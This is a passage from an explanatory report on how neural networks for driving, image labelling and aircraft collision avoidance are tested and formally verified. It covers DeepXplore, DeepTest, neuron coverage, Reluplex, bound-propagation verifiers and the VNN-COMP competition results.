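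Their second reason matters most for accidents. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures deliberately and may find one quickly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), published five months before Gilmer and colleagues' paper, made the related argument that resistance to attack is a simpler substitute for the real goal, a network whose worst behaviour is acceptable.

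The argument is sound, but it covers only the changes that the search is allowed to make. A network that withstands every change of 0.01 per pixel may still fail in fog, or when a truck appears side-on. Gilmer and colleagues were right that many papers claimed too much about security, though they accepted there were other good reasons to study small changes. Their survey also shows that the usual justification for much of this research in 2018 was an imagined attacker rather than a car crash or an arrest.

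### Cause, funding or opening sentence

The four incidents did not cause the work on understanding networks, which would have happened and taken the same direction without them. Katz and colleagues would probably have written their paper anyway, because the aircraft system needed checking. The case that the incidents influenced research is strongest for DeepTest and similar work on driving. Real errors also influenced Tian's later research, which used published reports to sort a network's failures into two types, bias and confusion between categories.

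An incident can also help researchers get funding for work they already wanted to do. This may well have happened, but the published acknowledgements provide little evidence of it because they list the funders and not what persuaded them. Huang and colleagues thank British funders for projects that include offshore robotics and methods for measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested. Sotoudeh and Thakur had a grant from the US National Science Foundation and a research award from Facebook, whose mistranslation they cite.

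Finally, an opening sentence can cite incidents to show readers why a technical problem matters, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's does with the four cases. Their experiments repair networks that label photographs, read foggy images of digits and advise aircraft, and none involves a car or a face recognition search. The deaths and arrests are a fair reason to care whether networks can be repaired. But the sentence is wrong about where the two papers on understanding came from, doubtful about the work of Katz and colleagues, and most plausible about DeepTest.

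## How are neural networks tested for dangerous errors?

DeepTest and an earlier tool, DeepXplore, search for a driving network's mistakes before it controls a car on the road. To recognise a mistake, a tester must know the right answer for each input.

Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. For recorded driving, the human driver can serve as one. A dataset from Udacity, an online education company, pairs each picture from a car's camera with the driver's steering angle at that moment. But if testers add fog to a picture, they have no record of how a driver would steer in that fog. People could label the altered pictures, but one DeepTest experiment produced 70,000 of them from 1,000 originals. At five seconds each, labelling them would take about 97 hours. Some inputs are hard even for experts to label. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noted in *DeepXplore* that a security professional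 has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it.

Two techniques from ordinary software testing avoid most of this labelling. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and compares their outputs. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have little or no effect on the output, then checks the output again. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sum of two long numbers can still check that a calculator gives the same total whichever number is entered first.

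### Comparing networks with one another

DeepXplore creates inputs that make networks disagree. It works as follows:

1. It takes a seed, an ordinary input to which all the networks give the same label, *c*.
2. It picks one network at random, *j*, and tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs.
3. It picks a neuron (another word for a node), *n*, that no test has yet activated, meaning that the neuron's output has never exceeded a chosen threshold.
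4. It calculates how the score below would change if each pixel's value increased, and alters the picture slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until network *j* disagrees with the others. Then it saves the picture, records which neurons the picture activated and moves on to another seed.

The score is:

Σ*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to label *c* for the input *x*, and the sum covers every network except *j*. *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of neuron *n*. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the search gives to changing network *j*'s answer and to activating new neurons, respectively.

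Suppose three networks are shown a picture of a car and assign the label "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The only other label is "face". DeepXplore picks the third network and a neuron whose output is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for pictures, the score is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 + 0 = 0.95. After several small changes to the picture, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.80 and 0.45, and the neuron's output is 0.6. The score has risen to 0.88 + 0.80 − 0.45 + 0.06 = 1.29, and the third network now labels the picture "face".

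DeepXplore's changes to a picture can be much larger than those in most adversarial examples, because the picture doesn't have to look the same as before. Pei and colleagues restricted the changes in other ways to keep the pictures realistic. In one set of tests, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole picture. In others, it could add a rectangle that blocked part of the view, or small black patches that imitated dirt on the lens.

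They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per network:

| Task | Networks | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 | 827 to 1,968 |
| Labelling photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | Three that the researchers designed | 789 to 1,253 |
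| Detecting malicious Android apps | Three based on published designs | 2,000 |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly. DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop, on average, to find each error. The networks it tested are old and mostly small by 2026 standards, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a current car's software fails.

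When networks give different labels to the same input and only one label can be right, at least one network is wrong. Differences in steering are harder to judge, because two slightly different angles may both be safe. DeepXplore also can't detect a mistake that every network makes.

Pei and colleagues seem to have underestimated how likely different networks are to make the same mistake. They considered it unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks trained on separate sets of digits shared some weaknesses, and the three steering networks had similar designs and learned from the same recordings. Pei and colleagues also suggested comparing cars from different manufacturers, and cited the crash that killed Joshua Brown as a case that Tesla's tests had missed. Comparing the cars would probably have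 shown no difference, because other manufacturers' cars of that period weren't designed to brake for crossing traffic either.

### Adding fog and rain

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied it to three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in Udacity's competition. DeepTest adjusts a road picture's brightness or contrast, adds fog or rain, or blurs, shifts, stretches, slants or rotates the picture. If the change isn't too large, the correct steering angle should stay nearly the same.

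Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore accepts an answer if:

(*θ̂* − *θ*ₜ)² ≤ *λ* × MSE

Here *θ̂* is the human driver's angle for the original picture and *θ*ₜ is the network's angle for the altered one. MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures, and *λ* sets the tolerance. The method still needs one human answer for each original picture, but can reuse it for every altered copy.

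The angles are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is 25 degrees. Chauffeur's reported mean squared error was 0.06. If *λ* is 5, DeepTest allows a squared error of up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, so it reports an error only when the angle is wrong by more than √0.30 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees.

With *λ* at 5, it reported 6,339 errors:

| Change to the picture | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple change | 152 | 129 | 49 |
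| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations chosen by a search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

Rambo's errors in fog made up almost two-thirds of the total, although Rambo had ranked highest of the three networks in the competition. It made the fewest errors in rain. A network's score on ordinary recordings was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a particular kind of weather.

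The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, *λ*. Reducing it to 1 raises the number of errors in rain from 741 to 6,133, and increasing it to 10 lowers the number to 63. Tian and colleagues looked through the 6,339 reported errors and judged 130 of them, or about 2%, to be false alarms, though they acknowledged that this check was subjective.

It can be hard to decide which changes to a picture are harmless. For example, if DeepTest rotates a picture by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may change too. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from a simple change, such as rotation, only if the network's average error stayed close to its average on the original pictures. This rule removes many false alarms, but it would also hide a real weakness that affected most pictures. Tian and colleagues did not apply the rule to fog and rain.

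DeepTest's fog and rain came from Photoshop effects, which can't reproduce every combination of sunlight and raindrops. The three networks also controlled only steering. A careful driver steers the same way in heavy rain but slows down, so testers would need a different rule for speed.

The altered pictures can also serve as training examples. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two-thirds of the foggy and rainy pictures, its mean squared error on the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Its error on ordinary pictures also fell slightly. But the remaining pictures came from the same recording as the training pictures and had the same artificial effects, so the result doesn't show that Epoch would steer better in real fog.

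In DeepRobust, a follow-up project described in his thesis, Tian looked for "weak" pictures, which a network is especially likely to get wrong after a small natural change. For driving networks, the best F1 score for finding these pictures was 78.9%. An F1 score is high only when a method finds most of the weak pictures and raises few false alarms. Testers could use such a method to decide which pictures to examine first.

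### Changing one word in a sentence

Metamorphic testing can also be used on translation software. A tester replaces one word with another of the same kind and expects the translation to change only at that word. Take this pair:

- "She drank a cup of coffee" should become "Elle a bu une tasse de café" in French.
- "She drank a cup of tea" should become "Elle a bu une tasse de thé".

If the software translated the second sentence as "Elle a cassé une tasse de thé", the French would mean that she broke the cup instead of drinking from it. A program could flag the pair by comparing the two French sentences word by word, without a correct translation of either.

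Some pairs cause false alarms. "She ran a race" and "She ran a company" differ by one word, but correct French translations use different verbs, so someone who reads both languages has to check the flagged pairs. The test also misses consistent mistakes. If the software replaced "drank" with "broke" in both sentences, the pair would pass.

A test of this kind could have revealed Facebook's mistranslation of the Arabic greeting by comparing the translations of the colloquial caption and the full, formal greeting, but only if a tester had thought to try colloquial spellings. Differential testing would also have revealed the error, because Google's translator gave a different wrong answer.

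### Testing a whole car in a simulator

DeepTest checks each steering angle separately, but on the road every angle affects what the camera records next. The same error can be harmless or fatal, depending on how long it lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) points 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane. After a tenth of a second it has drifted 7 cm sideways, which the next steering command can correct. After three seconds it has drifted 2.1 m, which could put it in the next lane.

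Networks that drive cars can be tested offline, on recorded pictures, or online, by having them steer a real or simulated car. Two studies, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), compare the two methods. Offline testing is cheaper, but it can't show whether a car would recover from a mistake.

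Testing driving software in a simulator is safer than testing it in real cars. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reported that carmakers commonly use detailed simulators to reduce the cost of testing. Two popular ones, CARLA and Udacity's simulator, are open source.

Testers can write scenarios by hand or let a program search for dangerous ones. A search typically has these steps:

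1. The testers choose what can vary, such as the car's speed, the lighting, and where a pedestrian starts and how fast she walks.
2. The simulator runs a batch of random combinations and gives each a danger score.
3. The search program keeps the most dangerous combinations, changes them slightly and runs them again.
4. When the time runs out, the program reports the collisions and near misses it has found.

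Tian and colleagues describe a 2016 project that used a search to test a system for warning drivers about pedestrians. It focused on situations that experts considered critical, such as people moving in the dark.

If the score records only collisions, the search has no guidance until the first one happens, so a graded score works better. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake 60 m from a pedestrian, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If it starts to brake at 30 m in another scenario, at the same speed, the time is 1.5 seconds, so the search would concentrate on variations of the second scenario.

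Testers search for simulated scenarios that are likely to cause a crash, so the share that end in one doesn't measure the crash rate on the road. If a search finds collisions in 50 of 1,000 scenarios, that doesn't mean the car will crash on 5% of its trips. To estimate a real crash rate, testers would have to know how often each scenario occurs in ordinary driving.

A simulation may also leave out the part of the system that fails. The 2016 project gave the warning system sensor data that other software had already processed, so it tested the rules for issuing a warning but not the recognition of pedestrians in images. A simulator that supplied Uber's software with a steady "pedestrian" label could not have revealed that the software erased Elaine Herzberg's tracking history when it changed her label. Simulating the camera images tests recognition too, but it introduces a distribution shift.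 A network trained on real photographs may respond differently to computer graphics, so it could fail in the simulator but work on the road, or the reverse.

Physical tests can show whether a simulated result is believable, as Thatcham Research's trials did for Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. But testers can't stage thousands of scenarios on a track.

Another team's tests can also be difficult to repeat. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying control software that uses neural networks. They found little work on making results repeatable, and no study that focused on defining the test configuration precisely. Without the exact settings, a second team can't tell whether a different result comes from the network or from the simulator.

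### How much testing is enough?

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This measure is almost useless for neural networks, because the same few lines of code process every input. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to run all the code for each of their 15 networks.

They proposed neuron coverage instead:

Neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

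The reasoning is that a neuron that was never active in testing may contribute to errors that no test has triggered. Huang and colleagues give the weights of a small network that can illustrate the measure. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons. ReLU replaces negative results with 0, and the threshold is 0.

| Neuron | Calculation | Output for *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | Output for *a* = 1, *b* = 0 |
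|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4*a* + *b* | 1 | 4 |
| Q | −2*b* | 0 | 0 |
| R | *b* − *a* | 1 | 0 |
| S | 2P − 7Q + R | 3 | 8 |
| T | 3P + 6Q − 5R | 0 | 12 |
| U | −P + 4Q + 9R | 8 | 0 |

The first test activates P, R, S and U, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The second test adds T, which raises it to 5/6, or 83%. Q always gives zero because *b* is never negative, so no further test can increase coverage. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so coverage would be 83% even if the network got both tests wrong.

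Results from the two early tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, suggest that high coverage is weak evidence of safety. The ordinary test files for the PDF networks activated every neuron, yet these networks misclassified about 4% of files. DeepXplore also found at least 789 disagreements for each network. One of the three networks inside Rambo reached 97% coverage with only 100 ordinary pictures, but Rambo had by far the most errors of the three systems tested with DeepTest.

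Pei and colleagues defended coverage as a way to find more varied errors. They ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term in its score and three times without it. Including the term reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first pair of runs, but the pictures were more "diverse" in every pair. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the original picture, and a larger change does not necessarily expose a different kind of error.

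Better evidence links active neurons to a picture's content. In one network that classifies digits, two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two pictures of different digits. The evidence for steering is mixed. Tian and colleagues reported a correlation between coverage and steering angle of 0.78 for the driving model Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo.

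*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the errors found by coverage-guided tools probably come from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from the coverage criteria. This is plausible for DeepXplore, whose score rewards disagreement between networks even if the picture activates no new neuron. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states a related objection.

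In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that tests with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs and favoured some of the network's possible answers over others. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that coverage-guided tests were less effective than tests that follow the gradient towards an error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated their work and also found the coverage-guided tests less effective.

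Supporters have mostly responded by proposing better measures. DeepGauge divides the range of each neuron's training outputs into sections. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and tests produce outputs of 1 and 9, simple neuron coverage counts that neuron as fully covered. DeepGauge with five sections counts it as 40% covered, because the tests reached only two sections. It also records outputs outside the training range. Another measure, surprise adequacy, compares each test with the training data and favours unfamiliar inputs, which makes it more relevant to distribution shift.

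In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) take into account how much each part of the network matters. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six structural coverage measures, so that testers can compare them. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue for also using measures that don't depend on the network's structure. Structural measures can take a lot of resources because developers retrain networks often, and using both kinds gives more assurance than using either alone.

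The argument over coverage continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies coverage by comparing neurons with the statements of an ordinary program. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, April 2026) critically reviews a newer measure that treats each layer separately and accounts for the distribution of that layer's outputs.

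Coverage may still help testers notice kinds of input they haven't tried, but the evidence doesn't support releasing a network because its coverage is high. A list of the conditions tested and the errors found in each would be more useful. For example, DeepTest found that Rambo failed thousands of times in fog, which gives its developers a specific weakness to investigate. But passing many tests can't rule out errors on untried inputs; that would require a mathematical proof.

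## What can be proved about a neural network before it is used?

To prove that a network never makes a particular error, someone must first specify a set of inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must meet. Together with the network, these make up the verification problem. A program called a verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. If the verifier runs out of time, it gives no answer.

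The set is usually far too large to test one input at a time. If each pixel value in a picture can rise or fall by up to 0.01, for example, the set includes every combination of those changes. A verifier checks the whole set at once by analyzing the network's weights.

### Why a proof can take so long

ReLUs make verification harder because each has two cases: inactive, when it outputs zero, and active, when it passes its input on unchanged. If the case for each ReLU were known, the network would reduce to weighted sums, and standard methods could answer the question quickly. But a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

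Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a property of a network with ReLUs is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But no known method always finds a counterexample or rules one out quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Their proof turns a well-known type of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of statements such as "*p* or *q* or *r*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate that statement:

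*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)

If all three values are 0, *y* is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* is 1. The network adds up the *y* values of all the statements, and the total equals the number of statements only if they are all true. So a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly. This result is about the worst case, and many useful questions are much easier.

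### A small proof from start to finish

Suppose a network computes *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), where *x* can be any number from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that its output is never negative. Testing *x* = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, but doesn't check the numbers in between.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each quantity:

1. *x* lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(*x*) does too.
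2. *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This range of −1 to 2 is correct but too wide to rule out a negative output. An output of −1 would require *x* to be 0 in the first ReLU and 2 in the second. The range includes −1 because plain intervals don't capture the fact that both ReLUs use the same *x*.

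A verifier can do better by splitting the problem at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU changes from inactive to active, and keeping the expressions in terms of *x*:

- From 0 to 1, the first ReLU gives *x* and the second gives 0. The output is *x*, which lies between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 2, the first gives *x* and the second gives *x* − 1. The output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, so the output is never negative. Splitting the problem but still using plain intervals would give a range of 0 to 2, which would be enough to prove this, but not that the output never exceeds 1.

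If the condition had been that the output is always at least 0.5, the verifier could have returned *x* = 0.25 as a counterexample, since *f*(0.25) = 0.25.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Trying every combination of cases is hopeless for a network with hundreds of ReLUs. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits:

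1. It writes the network's weighted sums as equations and adds limits that describe a violation of the condition.
2. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out. At first these need not match.
3. It adjusts the variables until all of them are within their limits.
4. If a ReLU's two variables don't match, it corrects one of them and goes back to step 3.
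5. If it has had to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.

If everything matches, Reluplex has found a counterexample, and if every case ends in a contradiction, it has proved the condition. As it works, it narrows the limits on each variable, which often leaves a ReLU only one possible state, active or inactive. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, this narrowing often settled all the others.

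The aircraft networks were a good subject for such proofs. The collision avoidance system originally looked up its advice in a table that took up over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for the certified computers on aircraft. The 45 networks needed less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so tests could not rule out a bad answer for a combination they had not covered.

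Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. The table gives the results for seven of the ten properties that Reluplex checked. Reluplex proved the other three, each on a single network.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
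| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
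| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample revealed a real discrepancy with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Other researchers have since used these networks to test methods of repair. The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the specification needed changing rather than the networks.

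Reluplex was slow, taking about 110 hours in total for the 41 proofs of the first property. By 2026 three verifiers could answer all 186 questions in a standard set based on the same ten properties, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Faster computers account for some of that improvement, but the methods have also changed.

### From cases to bounds

Abstract interpretation, a technique also used to verify ordinary programs, calculates a region that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole region satisfies the condition, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, there may be a real counterexample, or the region may be too large, as the range of −1 to 2 was in the small example.

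AI2, which Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018, brought this technique to image classifiers. It can use zonotopes, shapes that, unlike plain intervals, preserve some of the relationships between quantities. In the small example, the input to the second ReLU is *z* = *x* − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(*z*) lies between the parallel lines *z*/2 and *z*/2 + 1/2, and a zonotope can represent the strip between them. Substituting *x* − 1 for *z* puts the second ReLU's output between (*x* − 1)/2 and *x*/2. Subtracting it from *x* gives an output between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2. For *x* from 0 to 2, the output therefore lies between 0 and 1.5, which proves, without splitting anything, that it is never negative.

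DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, also puts one line above each ReLU and one below, but the lines need not be parallel. The lower line can be *αz* for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. In the example, the output is then at most *x* − *α*(*x* − 1), which reaches its largest value, 2 − *α*, when *x* is 2. A slope of 0 gives an upper limit of 2, and a slope of 1 gives the true limit of 1. DeepPoly chooses the slope by a simple rule. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes throughout the network to make the final range as narrow as it can.

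| Method | Range for *f*(*x*) | Proves it is never negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −1 to 2 | No |
| Parallel lines | 0 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Separate lines with the best slope | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Splitting at *x* = 1 and keeping the expressions | 0 to 1 | Yes |

In a deep network, each layer's overestimate widens the range for the next, so good lines alone are often not enough. Current verifiers also split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If those don't settle whether the condition holds, it picks a ReLU that could be either active or inactive, makes a branch for each case and calculates tighter bounds for both. It drops every branch whose bounds satisfy the condition and splits the others again. Graphics processors suit this work because they can calculate bounds for many branches at once.

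### How much can verifiers prove in 2026?

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a set of questions chooses the time limit for each one. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scores zero if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the year before. α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation with branch and bound, won in 2026. Its team had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in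 neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024).

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without branching, solved 46%.

Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples, so a solved question does not always mean a safe network. Almost a third of the questions concerned very small networks that classify sentences. Without those, the winner's share falls to 91%. The table gives its results for some groups of questions.

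| Task | Adjustable numbers in the largest network | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling photographs (vision transformers) | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Labelling photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
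| Labelling photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The size of a network doesn't reliably predict how hard a proof will be. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs stay on or stay off, which makes the proof easier. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, but they multiply quantities together and use functions more complicated than ReLU, which makes proofs harder. Even the largest network here is far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

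The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for driving. No tool proved that any of the networks would still give a sign the same label if each pixel changed slightly. Most of the weights in these networks are limited to +1 or −1, which is unusual, so the result may not apply to other networks.

These percentages don't measure how often verification would succeed on a new network, because teams propose the questions and vote on which to include, and some proposers remove the easy ones. The CIFAR-100 questions, for example, leave out pictures that a basic method could handle.

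### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can itself have bugs. In the 2021 competition, several verifiers gave opposite answers to the same question or returned invalid counterexamples. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) used 13 of these disagreements to help developers find the faults.

If one verifier reports that a network satisfies a property and another reports a counterexample, running the network on the counterexample shows which is right. But the faulty verifier's developers still have to find the bug, which is hard when the network has hundreds of neurons. The tool DelBugV shrinks the network in steps, keeping each change only if the verifiers still disagree. A step may combine two neurons, or fix a layer's ReLUs as active or inactive so that two layers can be merged. On average, DelBugV removed 96.8% of the neurons. It reduced one network from 1,306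 neurons to 11, few enough to work through by hand.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 such answers because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can run the network on a counterexample, but they usually learn that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while the next best tool claimed 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. Its claims may be correct, but the people who proposed these questions had already removed most pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so any false proofs would probably have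 gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions.

SobolBox, another entrant, sometimes reports that a condition holds without proving it. It samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and gives this answer if none of them breaks the condition. Its developer acknowledges that this gives high confidence but no guarantee. The competition still counted 204 such answers as verified.

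Rounding can also cause errors, because most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of each calculation. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex could not fully guarantee its answers because it used rounded arithmetic. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample if its output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, but they did not penalise a tool for reporting a proof that only such a near miss contradicted.

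That rule probably explains why no tool lost points on a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. At least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample, because the winner claimed 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples.

Two groups of questions test the verifiers. The first consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. SuperSimple got 14 of these 100 questions wrong. The second has counterexamples planted where the usual searches are unlikely to find them, and the winner's only error was on one of these questions.

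A better remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program could check. Katz and colleagues listed this as future work in 2017. It is still a long-term goal for the competition, though Ladner and colleagues note that research on it is growing.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier can only prove a precisely stated condition, and nobody can state "recognise every pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network gives a known picture the same label after any change to the pixels up to a set size.

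Critics can fairly call this a weak substitute. A proof about 200 photographs covers only those photographs and their near copies, and the next picture from a car's camera will almost certainly be neither. The changes are also very small. The vision transformer questions allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Another group of questions concerns a camera moving inside a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a robot at walking pace covers in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

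Proofs can cover larger changes if engineers train the network to make proofs easier, but the network then makes more ordinary errors. The table gives figures from Ladner and colleagues for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. "Proved correct" means that the network labels the picture correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Largest change per pixel | Labelled correctly | Proved correct |
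|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

This measure at least requires the network's label for the original picture to be correct, so a network that consistently labeled sloths as race cars would score badly. But someone must already know the correct label for each picture.

The objection is much weaker for the aircraft networks, whose inputs are a few measurements with clear meanings. But most of the dangerous errors covered in this report involve cameras or other sensors that produce thousands of numbers at a time.

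### Proofs about scenes and control loops

One reply to the objection is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have a second network generate the image. In a group of questions from Stony Brook University, this generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces a camera image. The network being checked then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. An engineer can then state a condition such as "if the vehicle is 20 to 21 metres away, the estimate must be between 19.5 and 21.5 metres" (these figures are invented).

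The best tools in 2026 answered 20 of the 21 questions of this kind, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges, which is much closer to what a driver cares about than a proof about tiny changes to each pixel. It doesn't cover pictures the generator can't produce, so if the generator's training pictures showed only the backs of vehicles, a proof wouldn't cover a truck seen from the side. A counterexample may come from an error in the generator, such as drawing the vehicle at the wrong distance, rather than an error in the network.

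A second reply is to prove properties of the whole control loop, in which a network's output moves a machine and the movement changes the next input. The aircraft proofs cover only the advice the networks give. They don't show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision, though Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with another to prove this too.

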